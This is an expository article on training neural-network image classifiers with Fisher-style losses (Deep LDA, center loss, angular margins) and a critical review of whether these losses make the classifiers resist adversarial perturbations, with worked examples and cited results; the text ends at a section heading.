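# Training neural networks to push classes apart: Fisher-style losses and resistance to adversarial perturbations

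## Fisher's discriminant, feature space and adversarial perturbations

A neural-network classifier converts an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers and uses those numbers to choose a class. Since about 2015, researchers have proposed training methods that push these internal numbers far apart for different classes and pull them close together within each class. The idea comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose linear discriminant of 1936 finds the projection of a data set that best separates its groups. Many of the researchers who applied it to neural networks also reported that their networks resisted adversarial perturbations (small malicious changes to an input that make a classifier err), or at least made the altered inputs easy to detect. Whether separating the classes brings these benefits depends on how distances between the internal numbers relate to distances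 between inputs, because an attacker changes the input.

### Fisher's problem

Fisher used the botanist Edgar Anderson's measurements of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species: setosa, versicolor and virginica. The four measurements were the length and width of each flower's sepals and petals, in centimetres. Mardia (2023) recounts in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* that Fisher asked which weighted sum of the four would make the difference between the species' averages as large as possible relative to the standard deviation within a species.

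The iris data show why Fisher divided by the spread. The averages of versicolor and virginica differ by similar amounts in sepal length (0.65 cm) and petal width (0.70 cm), but sepal length varies much more among flowers of one species. Dividing the squared difference between the averages by the sum of the two species' variances gives about 0.6 for sepal length and about 4.3 for petal width, so petal width separates the two species better.

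To treat all four measurements at once, write a flower as a vector x, the weights as a vector w, and the weighted sum as wᵀx. Two matrices hold everything the problem needs. For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the between-class scatter matrix and the within-class scatter matrix are

S_b = (μ₁ − μ₂)(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ and S_w = Σ₁ + Σ₂.

The number wᵀS_b w is the squared gap between the two class means after the weighting, and wᵀS_w w is the sum of the two variances after it. Fisher's criterion is their quotient:

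J(w) = wᵀS_b w / wᵀS_w w.

(Fisher's own wording has the gap over the standard deviation. Squaring that ratio does not change which w is best.) At the maximum the gradient of J is zero, which gives S_b w = J S_w w. Now S_b w equals (μ₁ − μ₂) times the single number (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀw, so it points along μ₁ − μ₂ whatever w is. S_w w must then point the same way, and therefore

w ∝ S_w⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂).

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". The factor doesn't affect J, because doubling w doubles both the gap and the spread. Multiplying by S_w⁻¹ lowers the weight on measurements that vary widely within a class and corrects for measurements that rise and fall together. The maximum of J is (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀS_w⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), a version of the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in units of the data's spread.

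With three or more classes, S_b measures the scatter of all the class means, and the best w is the eigenvector of S_w⁻¹S_b with the largest eigenvalue. On the iris data, this direction puts the most weight on petal width and the least on sepal length. Assigning each flower to the species with the nearest projected mean misclassifies only two of the 150, both versicolor flowers assigned to virginica. This is a lenient test because the weights were fitted to the same flowers. Mardia also tried Fisher's rule on sepal length and sepal width alone, which classified only 117 of the 150 correctly.

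Fisher (1938) already considered uses outside botany in *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements*, including distinguishing the sexes. The method needs only numerical measurements and class labels.

Fisher's ratio does not change when every value is multiplied by the same nonzero number. For two classes on a line, with means 0 and 4 and a variance of 1 each, the ratio is 4²/(1 + 1) = 8. Multiplying every value by 10 puts the means 40 apart but raises each variance to 100, so the ratio is 1600/200 = 8 again. The classes are no easier to separate. If the values are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies about 2.3% of each class both before and after the multiplication. In many dimensions, the ratio is likewise unchanged by any invertible linear change of the measurements, provided that w changes to match. The raw distance between class means is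 therefore a poor measure of separation by itself, and a training method that rewards only this distance can increase it just by scaling up the values.

### From measurements to learned features

Fisher took his four measurements as given, but an image doesn't come with such a convenient list. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and weighted sums of these numbers separate cats from dogs poorly.

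A deep network computes better measurements layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer before the output produces the feature vector φ(x), and the space of all such vectors is the feature space, which usually has far fewer dimensions than the input. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) uses networks that reduce a CIFAR-10 image to 64 numbers and an MNIST image, a 28 × 28 grey-scale handwritten digit, to 16.

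The output layer then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. During training, a function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j), and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Some networks replace the output layer with a simpler rule that assigns the input to the class whose centre in feature space is nearest.

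Fisher-style losses act on φ. They supplement or replace cross-entropy with a term that decreases as class centres move apart or as features move closer to their own class centre. Fisher kept the data fixed and looked for the best direction, whereas training with these losses moves the data in feature space, so a network can also lower such a loss by scaling up all its features.

### Attacks, and how researchers test against them

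In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make an accurate network misclassify it. Biggio and colleagues had independently found the same weakness while studying the security of support vector machines and neural networks. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with limited sensitivity, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that such perturbations take little compute to find but rarely occur by chance. This makes the problem different from Fisher's, because within-class spread measures how much ordinary examples vary, while the attacker picks a direction in which they may never vary.

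A perturbation needs a limit, or the attacker could swap the picture for another. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure of size, commonly L∞ or L2. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single value, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. The L2 size is the straight-line distance over all the values together. The two sizes are not interchangeable, since a shift of 8/255 in all 3,072 values has an L2 size of about 1.74. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

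In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker works without access to the weights or gradients, either by querying the network and using its scores to build the perturbation, or by building the perturbation on a different network, since it often works on the target too. Published tests focus on white-box attacks because they are harder to defend against.

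Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box attack. It starts at the original image, often after a small random shift. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which the loss grows fastest, and takes a step that way. If the result lies outside the budget, it moves back to the nearest allowed image. Then it repeats, typically for tens or hundreds of steps. As a formula,

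x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η ∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾)),

with η the step size and P the move back into the allowed set. Under an L∞ budget the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. A single step of size ε is an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The Carlini–Wagner attack goes about it differently, by looking for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. It broke a defence called defensive distillation in 100% of cases, after an earlier claim that distillation cut attackers' success to 0.5%.

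PGD depends on a useful gradient, so it can fail even when a network isn't robust. This is called gradient masking, where a defence looks strong only because gradient-based attacks can't get a useful gradient from it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe how scale alone can cause it. The gradient of cross-entropy multiplies the gradient of the correct class's score by p_y − 1 and that of every other class's score by p_i. When the network is nearly certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1, the other p_i are close to 0, and the gradient almost vanishes. Multiplying every score by a large positive constant can cause this without changing any decisions. With two classes and a gap of 4 between their scores, the losing class has a probability of about 0.018. Multiplying the scores by 10 reduces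 that probability to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. At gaps a little over 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero.

This happened in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, one of the defences that Croce and Hein tested. The network classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. An improved PGD attack on cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, but the same attack with a different objective reduced it to 41.16%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before the attack was enough to restore a usable gradient. Losses that spread classes apart in feature space risk the same problem, because larger feature distances tend to bring larger score gaps.

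The objective used in the successful attack divides the gap between the two highest scores by the gap between the highest and third-highest, so multiplying every score by the same positive constant does not change its value. Fisher's discriminant also uses a ratio to cancel scale.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled in 2020 so that a defence's designers would no longer have to tune the attacks against it. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other the rescaled objective. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. Square Attack uses random search and only the network's scores, so masked gradients do not hinder it. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Using different attacks matters because one can fail where another succeeds. On a CIFAR-10 network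 by Xiao and colleagues, FAB left accuracy at its clean level of 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44% and the four together reduced it to 18.50%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. A low score is enough to show that a defence is not robust, but an adaptive attack designed for a particular defence may still break it even if it scores well. For example, if a network classifies by nearest class centre, the attacker can replace the cross-entropy loss with one that moves the features directly towards another class's centre.

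Adversarial training is the defence against which all others have to be measured. At each training step it runs an attack such as PGD against the network in its current state and trains on the perturbed images that result. Formally, it looks for the weights θ that minimise the average over training examples of the worst loss within the budget:

min_θ E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner search multiplies the computation needed for training, and clean accuracy usually falls. The network that Madry and colleagues trained this way in 2018 correctly classifies 87.14% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 44.04% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The method also does not guarantee robustness, since PGD only approximates the inner maximum. Khan and colleagues still called it the most effective empirical defence in November 2026. Other kinds of defence without guarantees have fared worse. According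 to Brau and colleagues, input transformations, denoising steps and detectors have repeatedly withstood known attacks, then weakened under stronger or just better-tuned ones.

### From feature distance to input distance

What would it take for separation in feature space to protect the input? The missing quantity is the network's Lipschitz constant K, an upper limit on how far the features can move per unit of change in the input:

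‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

Suppose that the network classifies by nearest centre, that two class centres lie a distance d apart, and that some input's features sit exactly on its own centre. To change the class, the attacker must bring the features to a point at least as close to the other centre as to their own. Any such point is at least d/2 from the starting point, since otherwise the two legs of the journey from one centre to the other would add up to less than d. The features move at most K times as far as the input does. So the input must move at least

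d / (2K).

With d = 10, the guarantee is 10/40 = 0.25 for K = 20 and 0.025 for K = 200. If a CIFAR-10 image has its 3,072 values scaled from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over them, 0.25 changes each value by a little over one step on the 0–255 scale, and 0.025 by about a ninth of a step. The usual L∞ budget allows each value to change by up to eight steps.

Most inputs do not lie exactly on their class centre, so the guarantee also depends on the within-class spread. Khan and colleagues calculate the radius in feature space as half the difference between the distance to the nearest wrong centre and the distance to the right one, then divide it by K to get the guarantee. If an input's features have drifted 3 units towards the other centre in the example above, the distances are 7 and 3, the radius is 2, and with K = 20 the guarantee shrinks from 0.25 to 0.1. Tight classes and distant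 centres, the two properties Fisher sought, both increase the guarantee as long as K stays the same.

A loss on the features does not constrain K. Multiplying all features by 10 raises d from 10 to 100 and K from 20 to 200, so the protected radius d/(2K) stays at 0.25. Training could even raise K faster than d, which would shrink the radius. Khan and colleagues point out that forcing K down also shrinks the distances between centres, so the radius does not simply grow as 1/K. They call their theorem "somewhat trivial", which is fair, and similar reasoning goes back at least to *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku and colleagues, 2018), which applied it to the gap between class scores. Brau and colleagues conclude that a large gap is no evidence of robustness unless K is known and small. For an ordinary network, K is not known. Computing it exactly is NP-hard (in practice, out of reach for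 large cases) even with two layers, and the easily computed estimate, the product of the layers' separate constants, is usually far too large to give a useful guarantee. A separate line of work designs networks that keep K small by construction.

The bound d/(2K) is only a lower limit on the perturbation an attacker needs, so a small value does not prove that a nearby attack exists. Suppose the input is a single number, with every example of class A at 0 and every example of class B at 1. In one network, the feature is 0 up to an input of 0.49, rises steeply to 10 at 0.51, and stays there. In another, the same rise happens between 0.01 and 0.03. Both networks place the class means 10 apart with no spread, so Fisher's ratio is infinite in both. Both also have K = 500, so the bound guarantees 0.01 in each. But an attacker has to move a class A example by 0.5 to cross the boundary in the first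 network, and by only 0.02 in the second. The distances differ because the features of the training examples do not determine where the boundary lies between them.

### Two different claims

Papers on these losses make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the network still classifies perturbed inputs correctly, which robust accuracy measures. The second is that a defender can detect and reject perturbed inputs, even those the network would misclassify. Because the defender does not know which inputs are perturbed, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses a single symbol for any test input, clean or perturbed.

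The case for separation is stronger on the second claim than on the first. Suppose again that d = 10 and K = 20, that every class stays within 1 unit of its centre, and that the defender flags any input whose features lie more than 1 unit from every centre. The easiest input to attack has features 1 unit from their own centre, towards the wrong one. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer must move those features by at least 4, to the midpoint. An attacker who also wants to avoid being flagged must move them by at least 8, to within 1 unit of the wrong centre. The guaranteed minimum input change therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

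Testing whether the gain is real requires an adaptive attack. Standard attacks often stop soon after the predicted class changes, which leaves the features in the empty region between classes, where almost any distance-based detector will catch them. An adaptive attack adds the distance to the wrong class's centre to its objective and continues after the prediction changes. Some clean inputs also lie far from their class centre, so a stricter detection threshold catches more attacks but rejects more clean inputs. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, and even less if the attack targeted only the classifier.

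## Deep LDA, center loss and angular margins: Fisher's idea as a training loss

The researchers who first built Fisher's criterion into the training of deep networks wanted to improve accuracy, not security. They produced three kinds of loss. Deep LDA computes Fisher's ratio itself, center loss pulls the features of each class together, and angular margin losses require a minimum angular gap between classes. In 2018 another group claimed that center loss also makes networks resist adversarial perturbations, but a retest a year later found almost no effect.

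### Deep LDA

*Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Dorfer, Kelz and Widmer, 2015) replaced the softmax output of an image classifier with Fisher's analysis. Deep LDA's loss depends on how a whole batch of features is spread out, whereas cross-entropy scores each training example separately and does not directly constrain the layout of the features.

Networks train on mini-batches, small random samples of the training set. At each step the network turns the images in the batch into feature vectors, which had ten numbers each in these experiments. The covariance matrix S_c describes the spread of class c within the batch, and S_t describes the spread of all the features together, ignoring class. With C classes, the two scatter matrices are

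S_w = (1/C) Σ_c S_c and S_b = S_t − S_w.

Subtracting the within-class part from the total leaves the part that comes from differences between the class means. The loss then uses Fisher's eigenvalue problem with one addition:

S_b e_i = v_i (S_w + λI) e_i.

Each eigenvector e_i is a direction in feature space, and its eigenvalue v_i is Fisher's ratio along that direction, up to the small correction λ. Ten classes give nine such directions, because ten class means span at most nine dimensions.

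The term λI adds a small constant, here 0.001, to the within-class variance in every direction. A covariance matrix estimated from a limited sample understates the smallest variances, which makes the classes look far better separated along some directions than they are. Suppose the between-class variance along a direction is 0.01 and the true within-class variance is 0.002, so the ratio is 5. If the batch estimate of the within-class variance is 0.0002, the ratio jumps to 50. Adding λ changes the two ratios to 3.3 and 8.3. Multiplying all features by 10 makes λ matter less, but the eigenvalue can never exceed the uncorrected ratio, which does not depend on scale, so a network gains little by inflating its features.

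Dorfer and colleagues first tried to maximize the average of all the eigenvalues, but the network raised only the largest one. Suppose five classes give eigenvalues of 40, 12, 0.9 and 0.2. Raising 40 to 50 improves the average exactly as much as raising 0.2 to 10.2, and it is easier because it only moves apart classes that are already far apart. The classes that the network confuses stay confused. Dorfer and colleagues therefore averaged only the eigenvalues less than 1 above the smallest. In the example, the cut-off is 1.2, so the loss includes only 0.9 and 0.2. As the smallest eigenvalue grows, the cut-off rises with it, and the loss starts to raise other eigenvalues too.

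The gradient shows how the loss acts on the features. If H stands for the features of the batch, and each eigenvector has a length such that the within-class variance along it is 1, then

∂v_i/∂H = e_iᵀ (∂S_b/∂H − v_i ∂S_w/∂H) e_i.

The first term moves the class means apart along e_i, and the second tightens the classes along it. The second term is multiplied by v_i, so the better separated the classes already are along e_i, the more weight the gradient puts on tightening them relative to moving their means apart.

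Deep LDA needs large batches to estimate the scatter matrices well. Dorfer and colleagues used 1,000 images per batch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, compared with 128 for the same networks trained with cross-entropy. With ten classes, that is about 100 images per class instead of 13. The mean of 13 examples is typically off from the true class mean by 0.28 standard deviations in each direction, and the mean of 100 by 0.1. This error inflates the apparent distance between classes. GPU memory limited the batch size, which fell to 200 on STL-10 because its images are larger. Limiting the feature vector to ten numbers also helped, because a smaller covariance matrix takes fewer examples to estimate.

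After training, the network's weights are fixed, so Dorfer and colleagues could run LDA once more on the entire training set. This gives a stable projection and a linear boundary between each pair of class means, which are used to classify new images. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of the same architecture trained on cross-entropy. STL-10 contains 96 × 96 colour photographs in ten classes, with few labelled examples.

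| Test set | Training images | Cross-entropy | Deep LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 99.63% | 99.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 92.90% | 92.71% |
| STL-10 | 4,000 | 78.84% | 81.16% |
| STL-10 | 1,000 | 57.44% | 66.97% |

The difference on MNIST is eight of 10,000 test images, and on CIFAR-10 Deep LDA was slightly worse. Deep LDA made a real gain only on STL-10, and the gain was larger with fewer training images. The cause of this gain is less clear. In the 1,000-image test, a linear support vector machine trained on the same Deep LDA features reached only 55.92%, below plain cross-entropy, so the advantage there depended on the final classifier as well as on the features. When Dorfer and colleagues shrank the STL-10 images to 32 × 32 pixels, Deep LDA did worse than cross-entropy.

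### How a Fisher-trained network can collapse

Bolatov, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov (2026), in *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis*, showed that such training can fail even on synthetic data from three bell-shaped classes, the case for which classical discriminant analysis is designed. They first trained a small two-layer network on 20,000 examples to maximise the likelihood, which is the probability density that the model assigns to each example's features and label. The class means and a shared covariance matrix were learned alongside the network. The network placed two of the three classes on the same spot and reached 66.6% test accuracy, which is what a classifier scores if it recognises one class perfectly and guesses between the other two.

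The likelihood of an example depends on how close its features lie to the mean of its own class and how narrow the distribution around that mean is, but not on any other class. A network can therefore increase the likelihood without limit by squeezing each class to a point, even if two of the points coincide. Bolatov and colleagues then tried Fisher's criterion without restricting it to the smallest eigenvalues and got the same collapse.

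Bolatov and colleagues addressed this by fixing the class means in advance in a simplex arrangement, 6 units apart, and learning only the network, the class frequencies and a single variance. Accuracy on the synthetic data rose to 99.4%. On CIFAR-10 the model reached 90.41% when trained on the likelihood and 90.97% on Fisher's criterion, against 89.07% for an ordinary softmax output. The paper reports no adversarial attacks. Gradient descent on Deep LDA's loss is also poorly understood. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2026) notes that theory about which solutions training tends to favour has mostly dealt with cross-entropy-like and squared losses.

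### Center loss

Face recognition gave researchers a practical reason to want tight classes. A face system usually has to compare people who were not in its training set, so it can't use the output layer, which has one score per training identity. Instead, it compares the feature vectors of two photographs and declares a match if they are close enough. Cross-entropy guarantees only that a boundary separates the training classes, so two photographs of one person can still lie further apart than photographs of two different people.

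Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, added a penalty on the distance between each feature vector and a learned centre for its class. For an example x of class y with class centre c_y,

L_C = ½ ‖φ(x) − c_y‖²,

and the full training loss, summed over the batch, is

L = −log p_y + λ L_C,

where λ sets the balance between the two parts (it has nothing to do with the λ in Deep LDA). The gradient of L_C with respect to the features is φ(x) − c_y, so each example feels a pull straight towards its centre, in proportion to its distance.

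Ideally c_y would be the class mean. But the mean changes whenever the network does, and recomputing it would require a pass through the whole training set at every step. Wen and colleagues instead nudged the centres after each batch. If the batch contains n_j examples of class j, the update is

Δc_j = Σ (c_j − φ(x_i)) / (1 + n_j), then c_j ← c_j − α Δc_j,

with the sum running over those n_j examples. The 1 in the denominator avoids a division by zero when a class is absent, in which case its centre stays put. The factor α, between 0 and 1, stops a few mislabelled photographs from dragging a centre away. Suppose the features are single numbers, a centre sits at 0, and the batch holds three examples of its class at 2, 4 and 6. Then Δc = −12/4 = −3, and with α = 0.5 the centre moves to 1.5, well short of the batch mean of 4.

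Face researchers did not simply use Fisher's ratio because the traditional discriminant loss needs the entire training set at once. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point this out in *A Comprehensive Study on Center Loss for Deep Face Recognition*, a longer version of the earlier work. The 2016 experiments used about 700,000 photographs of 17,189 people in batches of 256, so most people in a random batch appear only once, and the spread of a class cannot be estimated from one photograph. Center loss avoids the problem by carrying the centres over from batch to batch, but it keeps only the class means and no information about the shape of the spread.

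Center loss cannot be used alone. If the network maps every image to the zero vector and every centre is also zero, L_C is 0, its lowest possible value, but the features carry no information. Training drifts that way because halving all features and centres cuts the loss to a quarter. The formula includes only each example's own centre, the same weakness that Bolatov and colleagues later found in the likelihood. Cross-entropy therefore has to separate the classes. It tends to enlarge the features, since larger score gaps lower it, while center loss tends to shrink them, and λ sets the balance between the two.

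The combination raised accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a test of deciding whether two photographs show the same person, from 97.37% with cross-entropy alone to 99.28%. On pairs of YouTube videos, accuracy rose from 91.1% to 94.9%. Wen and colleagues used λ = 0.003, and LFW accuracy stayed much the same over a wide range of λ values.

*Contrastive-center loss for deep neural networks* (Qi and Su, 2017) tries to fill the gap that center loss leaves. It compares each example's distance to its own centre with the sum of its distances to all the other centres, which brings the loss closer to Fisher's ratio.

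### Angular margins

The face-recognition losses that followed measured separation by angle. An output layer with no offset gives class j the score ‖W_j‖ ‖φ(x)‖ cos θ_j, where θ_j is the angle between the class's weight vector W_j and the features φ(x). These losses rescale every weight vector to length 1 and every feature vector to a fixed length s, so the score becomes s cos θ_j and depends only on the angle. All features then lie on a sphere, and each weight vector acts as the centre of its class. Fisher's ratio also removes the effect of scale, but does so by division.

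Fixing the scale does not by itself create a gap between the classes, so the next step is to make the training task harder than the real one. The loss lowers the score of the correct class by a margin m and leaves the other scores alone, which means that an example must beat the other classes with a handicap. *SphereFace* (2017) introduced a margin that multiplies the angle. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, subtracted a constant from the cosine, and Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, added a constant to the angle. All three fit the form

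L = −log [ e^(s·g(θ_y)) / (e^(s·g(θ_y)) + Σ_(j≠y) e^(s·cos θ_j)) ],

and they differ only in the function g. The table gives g for each, with the margin that worked best in Deng and colleagues' comparison. The last two columns show how far a feature may turn away from its own centre, towards one other centre, before the handicapped score falls behind. They assume two centres 90° or 60° apart.

| Loss | g(θ) | Best margin m | Limit, centres 90° apart | Limit, centres 60° apart |
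|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | cos θ | none | 45° | 30° |
| SphereFace | cos(mθ) | 1.35 | 38.3° | 25.5° |
| CosFace | cos θ − m | 0.35 | 30.7° | 9.5° |
| ArcFace | cos(θ + m) | 0.5 radians (28.6°) | 30.7° | 15.7° |

Take a feature at 40° from its own centre and 50° from the other, with s = 64, the scale that Deng and colleagues used. Without a margin, the two scores are 64 × 0.766 and 64 × 0.643. The network gives the right class a probability of almost 1, and the loss is about 0.0004, so training on this example has practically stopped. ArcFace adds 28.6° to the first angle, which lowers its cosine to cos 68.6° = 0.364. The correct class now has the lower score, and the loss is about 17.8. Training therefore keeps turning the feature towards its centre, and the two scores become equal at about 30.7°. If the features of both classes are at least that close to their centres, an empty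 wedge of at least 28.6° separates them.

The margin pushes training examples away from the boundary. At test time it is removed and the boundary returns to 45°, so it does not change the boundary's final position.

The columns also show how the three wedges change as the centres come closer. ArcFace's stays at 28.6°, SphereFace's narrows from 13.4° to 8.9°, and CosFace's widens from 28.7° to 41°, although its margin is constant in the cosine. Wang and colleagues objected to SphereFace's narrowing because similar-looking people most need a margin. They also derive an upper limit on CosFace's margin, which cannot exceed 1 minus the largest cosine between two centres. A margin of m = 0.35 can therefore be met only if all centres are at least 49.5° apart, so the loss pushes classes apart as well as tightening them. By the same reasoning, ArcFace's margin needs centres at least 28.6° apart, while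 SphereFace's has no such minimum.

SphereFace was also the hardest to train. Its original version required a whole-number margin, which made the correct-class score fall so steeply with the angle that training became unstable. Its designers had to mix in ordinary cross-entropy. Deng and colleagues dropped the whole-number requirement and had no trouble training it. With the same network and training photographs, ArcFace reached 95.15% on AgeDB-30, a face test with large age differences, compared with 94.56% for CosFace and 91.70% for SphereFace. On the easier LFW test, all three scored between 99.11% and 99.53%.

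Deng and colleagues also tested Fisher's two aims separately, adding one term at a time to the normalised cross-entropy loss. Reducing the angle between each example and its own centre improved accuracy on the two harder face tests. Increasing the angles between the centres improved accuracy only slightly. Adding either term to ArcFace did not improve accuracy further. In this setting at least, tightening the classes mattered more than moving the centres apart, perhaps because cross-entropy had already spread the centres well.

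### What each loss controls

Deep LDA acts on the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, in the directions where that ratio is worst. Center loss acts on within-class spread, in plain distance, and leaves the between-class distance to cross-entropy. Angular margin losses act on the gap at the boundary between an example's own class and its rivals, and they get both tighter classes and more distant centres as side effects. (Triplet loss, another staple of face recognition, sets a similar gap between individual examples.)

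None of these losses limits the network's Lipschitz constant K. For the angular losses, the earlier bound d/(2K) takes a different form. An example that meets ArcFace's margin of 0.5 radians lies at least 14.3° from the true boundary. If its feature vector has length r before rescaling, an attacker must move that vector by at least r sin 14.3°, or about 0.25r. This requires changing the input by at least 0.25r/K. The margin sets the factor 0.25, but r and K depend on training.

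Wang and colleagues came close to claiming robustness when they wrote that normalised cross-entropy is fragile, because any small perturbation near the boundary can change the decision, and that a cosine margin makes this less likely. Their argument holds for perturbations of the features. Their experiments measured face recognition accuracy, which does not show how much a photograph would have to change to cross the margin.

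The scale s of an angular-margin network can also interfere with attacks. With s = 64, two scores can differ by as much as 128, which is enough to cause the gradient masking by scale that Croce and Hein describe. A PGD attack on cross-entropy could then fail for purely numerical reasons.

### Center loss under attack

Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018), in *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*, argued that adversarial perturbations exist partly because ordinary training leaves classes spread out, with sparsely populated regions between them. They reasoned that tighter classes leave the attacker less room. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy plus center loss, and set λ = 1, more than 300 times the value in the face experiments.

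They define robustness as the size of the input change that a network tolerates, but then treat it as the distance in feature space needed to move a point from one cluster to another. The two agree only if K is known. One of their plots illustrates how poorly raw feature distances measure robustness. For an MNIST network with two features, the axes span several hundred units under cross-entropy and about 15 once center loss is added. The classes therefore ended up far closer together in absolute terms, yet accuracy under a single-step FGSM attack with a budget of 0.3 (presumably on a pixel scale of 0 to 1) was higher with center loss, at 78.93% against 70.34%.

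The main results are average accuracies on CIFAR-10 across five networks of each type, listed first for cross-entropy alone and then for cross-entropy with center loss.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Single pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 93.42 / 92.36 | 71.91 / 69.56 | 8.47 / 27.61 | 8.98 / 47.06 | 77.41 / 78.50 |
| ResNet18 | 94.97 / 94.52 | 68.64 / 74.29 | 0.81 / 29.26 | 0.00 / 59.57 | 84.16 / 84.68 |
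| DenseNet40 | 94.37 / 93.91 | 55.44 / 69.92 | 0.29 / 23.91 | 0.00 / 0.18 | 81.16 / 81.16 |

A rise from 0.81% to 29.26% under PGD, with almost no loss of clean accuracy and no adversarial training, would be a large gain for little extra computation, but there are several reasons to doubt it. Agarwal and colleagues state a budget only for the FGSM attack on MNIST, so their CIFAR-10 figures cannot be compared with anyone else's. The Carlini–Wagner attack should nearly always succeed without a budget, because a large enough change can turn any image into another. An accuracy of 59.57% therefore means either that Agarwal and colleagues capped the perturbation without saying so or that the attack's search got stuck. Which attack was stronger also depended on the network. ResNet18 was twice as accurate under Carlini–Wagner as under PGD, while DenseNet40 was 23.91% accurate under PGD and almost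 never correct under Carlini–Wagner.

The black-box test supports the same conclusion. Center loss made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 against the single-pixel attack, which does not use the network's gradients. On CIFAR-100 it helped one network by 2 points and hurt the other two by 1.8 and 5.8 points. Even a sound defence could perform differently against a different type of attack, but a benefit that appears under gradient-based attacks and disappears without gradients is a common sign of gradient masking.

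Agarwal and colleagues also added center loss to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under an iterative attack similar to PGD rose by 4 to 6 points, for example from 60.45% to 66.10% with ResNet18. On CIFAR-100, it rose by 1.6 and 3.9 points for two networks and fell by 8.6 points for DenseNet40.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) repeated the test with stated budgets in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*. They were proposing a competing loss with preset class centres, so center loss was a baseline they hoped to beat. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with PGD in steps of 2/255. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a specific one. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

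| Attack | Cross-entropy | With center loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| PGD, 10 steps, untargeted, ε = 8/255 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| PGD, 50 steps, untargeted, ε = 8/255 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| PGD, 10 or 50 steps, targeted, ε = 8/255 | 1 or less | 1 or less |
| PGD, 50 steps, untargeted, ε = 16/255 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The 0.7-point gain from center loss overstates its benefit. Targeted PGD reduced both networks to 1% accuracy or less, so by AutoAttack's rule neither has meaningful robustness. A 1,000-step Carlini–Wagner attack changed the class with an average L2 perturbation of only 0.07 for both networks. On CIFAR-100, center loss raised accuracy under ten-step untargeted PGD from 8.0% to 10.2%, but targeted PGD again reduced accuracy to 1% or less.

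Center loss had a clearer advantage under one attack in the retest, SPSA. This attack estimates the gradient from the network's outputs on many randomly shifted copies of the image, without using the weights. Under the untargeted version at 8/255, accuracy was 6.0% with center loss and 1.2% without. But SPSA is stronger with more copies, and Pang and colleagues used only 128 here. When they used 8,192 against a network trained with their own loss, its accuracy fell from 57% to 37%. PGD, which uses the weights, broke the center-loss network almost completely, so the 6.0% mostly reflects a weak attack.

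The retest doesn't exactly replicate the 2018 experiment. Pang and colleagues took their center loss settings from the original face paper, where λ was far below the value of 1 that Agarwal and colleagues used. A larger λ pulls features harder toward their class centres, which might produce tighter classes and a somewhat different result. Pang and colleagues' own explanation is that the pull can never be strong enough. Because the centres move with the features, center loss needs cross-entropy to keep the classes apart, so the network has to trade compactness against separation throughout training.

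## Max-Mahalanobis LDA networks: class centres placed as far apart as possible

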